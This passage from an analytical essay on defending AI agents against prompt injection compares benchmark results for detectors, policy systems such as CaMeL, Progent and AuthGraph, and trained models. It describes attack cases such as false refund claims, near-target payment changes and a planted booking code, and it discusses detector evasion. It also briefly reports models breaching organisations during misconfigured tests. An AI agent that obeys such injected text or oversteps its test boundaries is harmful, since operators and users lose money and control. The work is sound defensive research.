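| DRIFT, with plan checks | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
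| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |

Progent, the tool policy written by a model, only reduced attack success from 17.0% to 15.4%. In a closer look at two models, the agents proposed 116 calls that carried out the attack, and Progent blocked eight. Even the small overall drop is a doubtful success, because attack success fell only in the office setting, where Progent also cut task completion from 92.1% to 43.6%. Attack success rose slightly in the other two settings.

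CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate. The researchers wrote its policies so that consequential arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, had to come from trusted fields. A rule like this should stop the false refund. But CaMeL completed only 60 of 450 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 429 for the undefended agent. In the marketplace setting it completed 9 of 155.

An agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so the 1.3% can't all be credited to the trust rule. A rough correction is to divide completed tasks by successful attacks, using only runs under attack. This gives 4.9 for the undefended agent, 11.1 for CaMeL and 14.1 for DRIFT's detection and removal. By this measure CaMeL is better than no defence but worse than the detector, although the detector offers no guarantee and an attacker could adapt to it. A fairer test would compare attack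 success on only the tasks CaMeL can finish.

The averages also don't show the effect of repeated attempts. Each case had up to 18 attacks, three for each kind of belief. For a typical undefended model, at least one attack worked in 51 of the 90 cases. With detection and removal the number was still 32, and with CaMeL it was 6.

None of the attackers adapted to a particular defence, so one who did might do better. Zhang and colleagues did rewrite attacks to evade a separate detector, and the share of false claims about the current state that it flagged fell from 66% to 32%. The rewritten claims were no more successful against DRIFT, but the researchers had not targeted its detector. The runtime defences were the researchers' own adaptations of published systems, so the originals might behave differently.

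### Wrong answers close to the right one

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer, stronger models resist near-target injections, in which the attacker asks for an outcome that resembles the correct one. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0, and the attacker uses text in an unrelated transfer to tell the agent to make the payment 51.0. In an ordinary benchmark attack on the same task, the attacker tells the agent to change the user's password.

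Unlike the false claims in the Amazon benchmark, most of these attacks are plain instructions, and only the goal has moved closer to the user's task. The table gives the share of samples in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Text tasks, unrelated goal | Text tasks, near-target error | AgentDojo, unrelated goal | AgentDojo, near-target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
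| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 21.5% |

The very low rates for unrelated goals evidently don't carry over to near-target goals. Despite its defensive training, MetaSecAlign has the highest rate of the four models in the table for near-target errors on text tasks.

For agents, some of the gap between near-target attacks and attacks with unrelated goals may come from how success was measured. A near-target attack counted as successful if the agent made the matching tool call, while most attacks with unrelated goals had to change the simulated environment. The model that wrote the near-target attacks also saw the user's request and a correct answer, which a real attacker would have to guess. Many of the errors are minor, such as a payment scheduled one day late.

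Gong and colleagues tested the models without any runtime defence. A rule that copied the amount from the user's last payment to the same recipient would have prevented the change from 50.0 to 51.0, however persuasive the text was. No similar rule exists to stop a summary from leaving out a symptom.

### True claims that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that part of the problem has no solution. In their example, someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if this is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false.

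They present the argument informally, but its core is easy to write down. Let o be everything the system can observe and f(o) its decision. If o is the same whether the claim is true or false, then f(o) is also the same, so the system either pays the liar or refuses the honest employee. Neither better training nor stricter code can change this while o stays the same.

Designers can solve this by adding a source of information that the sender can't write to. If the company records approvals in its own system, code can look up whether the department head approved this refund. The argument therefore applies only to claims that nobody can check at the time of the decision, a smaller group than one would expect from the title.

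Current tools handled unchecked claims badly in their experiments, which used pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version of each email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Two detectors from Meta tried to tell the versions apart and scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors saw only the email, but recognizing the false claim requires comparing it with the user's actual request.

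In another test, users asked only for a summary, but a Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, and the version with SecAlign training replied to 88.2%. The false claim explains little of this, because the two models also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the neutral emails. The result is better evidence that a model trained against injections can still be bad at keeping to what the user delegated.

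### Naming the source for each decision

To keep the wrong source from deciding, Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt that named the authoritative sources in each setting, such as platform policies and verified records in a marketplace. Attack success fell from 17.0% to 8.9% overall and from 11.1% to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents completed 99.3% of the tasks that contained no attack. The researchers warn that the prompt may work less well elsewhere because it states the same principles they used to build the cases. This defense also relies on the model to enforce those principles.

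*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, a system that enforces the choice from outside the agent. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and specifies which tool's results may supply each critical argument. For a flight booking, the flight code must come from the flight search. In the paper's example, a hotel listing contains an injection with the code EVIL-123. The checker blocks the booking because this code isn't in the flight search results.

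On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, while task completion fell only from 79% to 76%. On the more open-ended AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and completion from 53% to 51%. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. AuthGraph's trade-offs are much better than CaMeL's in the Amazon benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues did not test AuthGraph, so its performance there is unknown.

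If the checker finds no exact match, it asks a language model whether the value came from the right source, and that model can make mistakes. The rule also applies to whole tools rather than to individual fields. In the camera dispute, a single tool returns the order, the listing and both parties' evidence, so a false amount in the buyer's evidence would count as coming from the permitted tool. The shop would need a label on each field, as FIDES has. Even then, the rule limits only where a value comes from. If the search returns two real flights, a false claim that one is cancelled can still make the agent book the other.

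ARGUS judges whether harmless evidence supports an action, instead of applying fixed rules about sources. On Weng and colleagues' own benchmark, it reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, with 87.5% of tasks completed when there was no attack. The corresponding figures on the Amazon benchmark were clearly worse, at 9.8% and 78.9%. The tasks, models and implementation all differed, but ARGUS also depends on a model to decide which content is harmless, and a false statement of fact contains few signs of an attack for that model to detect.

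### Fewer values, or a limited loss

Code can also restrict the values themselves. A rule that no refund may exceed the recorded price blocks a refund of $1,074.99, whichever of the six reasons the buyer gives. For a software project, code could limit outside contributors to read access.

This works less well when the harm comes from choosing the wrong one of several values that must all stay available. In the camera dispute, the agent has to be able to approve or deny the refund, so the seller only needs to get it to make the wrong choice. In 38 of the 90 Amazon cases, the harm is in free text, such as a false statement in an email or a case note. A list of permitted values can't cover those cases unless the operator gives up free text, as the shop did with its standard letters.

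Where several values must stay open, the operator can accept a loss of known size. Let P be the set of permitted values and v* the right one. The worst result of tampering is

max over v in P of loss(v, v*)

In the refund example, a buyer with a scratched lid is owed 15 dollars and the code caps each refund at 120, so a lie about the damage costs the shop at most 105 dollars. If thirty buyers lie successfully in a year, the shop loses up to 3,150 dollars. It might decide that inspecting every parcel would cost more. Because this estimate assumes every lie succeeds, the shop doesn't need to know the attack success rate, but it has to guess how many buyers will lie unless it also caps total refunds.

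A cap on payments also protects only the party that pays. If the platform wrongly refuses a refund, the camera's buyer loses $2,799.99, and no limit on the platform's payments prevents that. Other losses have no natural limit, such as the harm that can follow when an engineer relies on a false pressure reading.

### Lies from the proper authority

The buyer who invents a shop policy is lying about a decision that belongs to the shop, so code can defeat the lie by reading the policy from the shop's own records. This doesn't work when the lie comes from the source the code relies on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker tampers with the flight search itself, a false flight code passes their check because it does come from the permitted source.

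The same problem arises when the system works as intended and its label is accurate. Weng and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. If someone has added a note to the bill asking for a service charge to be paid to a different account, that is an injection, and a rule about the payee can stop it. But if the electricity company itself overstates the amount due, the agent pays the right account the amount on the real bill, and the label, the source and the tool call are all correct.

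A more robust model wouldn't help either, because it would be following the user's request to pay what the bill says. Code can flag a bill three times as high as last month's, but a cold winter can also triple a bill, and a dishonest company can avoid the flag by adding only 5%. To catch the lie, the user needs evidence that the company does not control, such as a meter reading.

The refund assistant has the same gap. The buyer is the right person to say what arrived in the parcel, so a buyer's lie about the damage passes every check described so far unless the shop asks for the item back.

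## What the controls cost, and how they combine with a robust model

If the shop asked for every damaged item back, it could catch most lies about damage, but it would have to pay the postage, and honest buyers would wait longer for their money. Software controls have similar drawbacks, because some legitimate tasks take longer or fail. Whether the controls are worth using depends on how much protection they add to the model's own robustness.

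### What survives a change of model

The main argument for relying on architecture is that the limits it imposes don't depend on the model, while robustness varies widely between models and newer ones are not reliably better. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. It planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and program output that the agents encountered during 40 software tasks. Average attack success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, although the lowest figure came from runs that a spending limit had cut short. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 26.3% of attacks, while the much smaller GPT-5-Nano followed 8.4%. A company that changes its model therefore has to measure robustness again.

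A short test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When Deep and colleagues put security rules at both ends of a prompt, 0.4% of attacks caused a leak in a test of 25 rounds. Over 277 rounds, the rate was 3.8%, and the severity score of the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95.

A monitor determines which attacks can succeed, but how often they succeed also depends on the model. With Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor, attacks succeeded six times as often on the larger Qwen model as on the smaller one, but every successful attack used the same false pressure report. An operator can find that weakness by reading the monitor's policy before choosing a model.

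The other advantage is that an auditor can read the shop's refund policy and compare each line with the shop's own rules, which nobody can do with a model's weights. But auditors can still miss flaws. The simple argument checks that let through 18 of 33 attack variants would have looked reasonable to someone reading them.

### Work that nobody can plan in advance

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, favour architectural controls but argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that a fixed plan is often too rigid. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The plan calls an address that the provider has retired, so the service returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new address in the documentation and continue, but an agent that has to follow its original plan can only repeat the failed call.

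The planner could add a branch for this error, but it can't foresee every error, and an attacker who can cause errors could choose which branch runs. When debugging, the planner can write even less in advance, hardly any of the plan, because each failed test determines which file the agent should open next.

The loss in completed tasks depends on how often tasks require replanning. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Suppose a system with a fixed plan completes every task except those that require replanning. It would score 94% on AgentDojo, so that benchmark hides most of the loss. It would score zero on the AgentDyn benchmark, because Li and colleagues designed all 60 of its tasks to require replanning.

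AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5, and each contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the user to log in first. This explains why CaMeL completed none of them in the tests of AuthGraph. Li and colleagues think Progent does badly because a model struggles to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools. Besides these architectural defences, two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, also reduced completion to nearly zero because they could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones.

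Neither benchmark represents an average workload. Li and colleagues chose tasks that would expose rigid defences, and one of those colleagues, Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote the paper that argues for replanning. The refund assistant's work is closer to AgentDojo's tasks, since every complaint goes through the same few steps.

A better design can recover some of the lost tasks. *ROPE* (2026) reports that its system kept attack success on AgentDyn at or below 0.3% for every model and, at best, completed 84% as many tasks as an undefended agent. In one task, the user had left some of the steps to be specified in an email. DRIFT refused to copy a code repository because that step was not in the original plan, while ROPE finished the task. However, the attacks in these tests were static.

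*ActGuard* (2026) points out that a defence can use few tokens simply because it rejects tasks early, so the fair measure is compute per completed task. In the small-model test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent needed about 25 times as many model calls per completed task as the undefended agent.

### Changing the plan without trusting the page

If an agent's plan has to change during a task, its policy has to change too. An agent investigating a crash may discover that the evidence is in a log file nobody mentioned, and need permission to read it. But the reason for the change comes from material that an attacker may have written. Progent's solver can check whether a new policy grants more than the old one, but not whether the user's task justifies the extra permission.

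Xiang and colleagues think some of these decisions need a language model, because no set of rules covers every context. For instance, when the billing agent proposes a new address, ordinary code can't easily judge whether the address belongs to the same service or introduces a risky source. They would let a model decide, but show it only a structured record of the task and the proposed change, not the web page that prompted the change. The model could only approve or reject the change.

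This limits the attack but doesn't prevent it, because the proposed address is itself text that an attacker may have chosen by influencing the proposal. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model in this position rules out a complete formal guarantee. For general-purpose agents, they aim to make crude attacks fail and successful ones require knowledge and investment. They also expect that training a model to judge short records of one kind is easier than training it to resist any text during any task. This is plausible, but their position paper contains no measurements of the design.

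They also propose having the model state which instructions it intends to follow. Code then traces each one to its source, and can block those from outside or ask the user. But a corrupted model might follow an instruction it did not state. Training alone also leaves open whether a model that notices an injection in a document and ignores it should still rely on the rest of that document. They think it probably should not in many settings.

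Some cases need a person because the request is ambiguous. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, even a perfect model can't know whether that means emails with a deadline tomorrow or emails with a certain label. A bug report that tells a coding agent to download and run a program to reproduce the fault is more dangerous. The developer may want the agent to do this, or the report may be an attack, and human programmers are fooled by such attacks too. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking clarifying questions at the start and learning from earlier answers, which would also tire human reviewers less.

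### Rules with gaps, and boundaries set up wrongly

A single rule can be too strict for one request and too loose for another. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo's payment tool, which requires the recipient to come from the user and to be allowed to see all the payment's details. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the account number comes from the bill rather than the user, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on a web page. An injection on that page can raise the amount, and the rule allows the payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

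Zhang and colleagues' tests on refund disputes and other cases show why a policy needs to cover the arguments of tool calls. In the two models whose calls they examined, every block by DRIFT or Progent came from a check on a call's arguments. Progent's list of permitted tools stopped none of the attacks, and neither did DRIFT's check on whether a call fitted the plan. Other layers can only partly make up for missing rules. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human review reduced the average harm from 1.62 to 0.80 when a fifth of the rules were missing, but with a complete policy and the same review it was 0.27.

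A sound design also fails if someone installs it wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Misconfiguration is a serious objection to these controls, because an operator who trusts a boundary may give the model more freedom behind it. But operators can test a boundary without a model. Because the boundary should hold whatever the model outputs, a tester can write the forbidden calls by hand and check whether any get through.

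### Two controls that barely helped

The most awkward evidence for architecture comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tried two controls on their command-line agents. These agents have only one tool, a shell, which runs any command the model writes. The first control, modelled on CaMeL, derived a policy from the user's request and checked commands that could have outside effects. The second adapted Progent by splitting each command into basic operations and blocking any that were not on a list. Each figure for attack success below covers about 200 combinations of attack and task:

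| Model | Attack success, no control | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed, no control | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
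| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the difference in attack success was too small to distinguish from chance. Attacks succeeded more often in the tenth, which tested Progent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. The trained defence MetaSecAlign reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a large one.

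Random variation could have hidden a modest benefit. For GPT-4o-mini with Progent, the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 13 percentage points, but not with the near-zero rates that Progent achieved on AgentDojo. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they tested their own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, and that the results don't extend to every version of either. Their adaptation of CaMeL left out the interpreter and the isolated reading model, which provide much of the original's protection.

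The scoring matters more, because it favours training over controls. A language model read each agent's reasoning and commands, and counted an attack as successful if the agent adopted the attacker's goal, even if the agent achieved nothing. Training changes what the model tries to do, but a control only blocks the harmful command, so a blocked attack could still count as a success. In Zheng and Yang's terms, the comparison counts proposals more than effects. The judge was also unreliable, missing 24 of the 60 compromised runs that people had identified in a sample.

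The choice of attacks may also explain some of the result. CaMeL's rules on data flow are best suited to preventing data theft, and none of the twenty attacks in this comparison stole data. Several made small edits to project files, such as lowering a version number or requiring an outdated software package. A programming agent has to edit such files to do its work, so a policy that permits the work may also permit these attacks.

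These objections weaken the finding about safety, but they don't explain Progent's lost tasks. Narrow permissions are hard to write for a shell because one command can do almost anything. When the work allows it, an operator can replace the shell with a few specific tools, as the shop does with its refund tool. A programmer who wants an agent to fix arbitrary faults can't do this.

### A model that resists hundreds of attempts

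Training has also improved since attackers broke the earlier defences. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on attacks that a search strengthened against it during training. Like Dhouib and colleagues' self-distillation method, their method uses the original model's behaviour on clean text as the standard. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts on each AgentDojo task succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary work.

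For a general assistant, this is a better tradeoff than with most of the monitors, since the user loses almost no tasks. But the designers ran the tests themselves, and an attacker who succeeds in one case out of eleven is still dangerous if the agent can move money. The designers also assume that attackers can't use the model's weights, although the weights are published. They justify this by arguing that attacks computed from weights tend to be gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

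Chen and colleagues also assume that something outside the model labels which text to trust. If a buyer's message arrives labeled as the clerk's request, the model has not been trained to resist it. Even a robust model therefore depends on correct provenance labels.

### Multiplying the two chances

Let p be the probability that the model obeys an attack, and q the probability that an obeyed attack fits within the actions the controls permit. One attempt then succeeds with probability

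p × q

Training lowers p and a narrower policy lowers q. For a single attempt, halving either one has the same effect.

Repeated attempts make a difference. An attacker who rewrites a message may get a different response from the model, but the policy gives the same answer to the same call. Suppose the attack fits the policy in a share q of tasks and never fits in the rest. If the attacker makes k independent attempts on each task, the expected success rate is

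q × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

As k grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches q. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Model obeys (p) | Attack fits (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% (no controls) | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.2% |

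An attacker needs more attempts to corrupt a more robust model, but the policy limits what they can achieve however many times they try. This matters most where attempts are easy to make, as they are for anyone who can send email.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the combination by adding spotlighting and an injection detector to their strictest monitor:

| Simulated test | Monitor alone | Monitor with prompt defences |
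|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one attempt | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, up to 25 adaptive attempts | 8% | 8% |
| Attack success, fully corrupted model | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Honest tasks completed | 98% | 93% |

The prompt defences stopped most single attempts but did not change the worst case, and they lowered the completion rate by about 4.5 percentage points. This is partly due to the assumptions that the simulated defences weaken with every attempt and that a fully corrupted model, by definition, ignores them. The limit also rose from 8% to 23.1%, probably because the corrupted model tried every attack in the library. So q stays fixed only while the attacker has the same goals, and a worst-case figure has to include every harmful action that the policy permits.

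In some tests, persistence doesn't bring p close to 1. Attacks on the model trained by Chen and colleagues still failed in more than nine cases out of ten after 800 attempts. If some tasks withstand every attempt, the final success rate stays below q.

The real models in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues also did better than the simulation. With the monitor and the prompt defences together, none of the 156 attacks succeeded on either Qwen model. The prompt defences stopped the false pressure readings that the monitor had to allow. The larger model still completed every honest task, but the smaller model's completion rate fell from 71% with the monitor alone to 44%. The detector was the same small model with a different prompt, so it may have rejected a lot of harmless text. The attacks were fixed, and nobody tried to optimise one against the detector.

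Averaging q across attacks can also hide which ones a more robust model would help prevent. If a buyer asks the refund assistant to pay a new account, q is zero, so a more robust model makes no difference. But q is one when the buyer tries to persuade the assistant that a scratched lid is unusable, so that attack succeeds with probability p. The shop should therefore compare models by testing them on false reports of damage.
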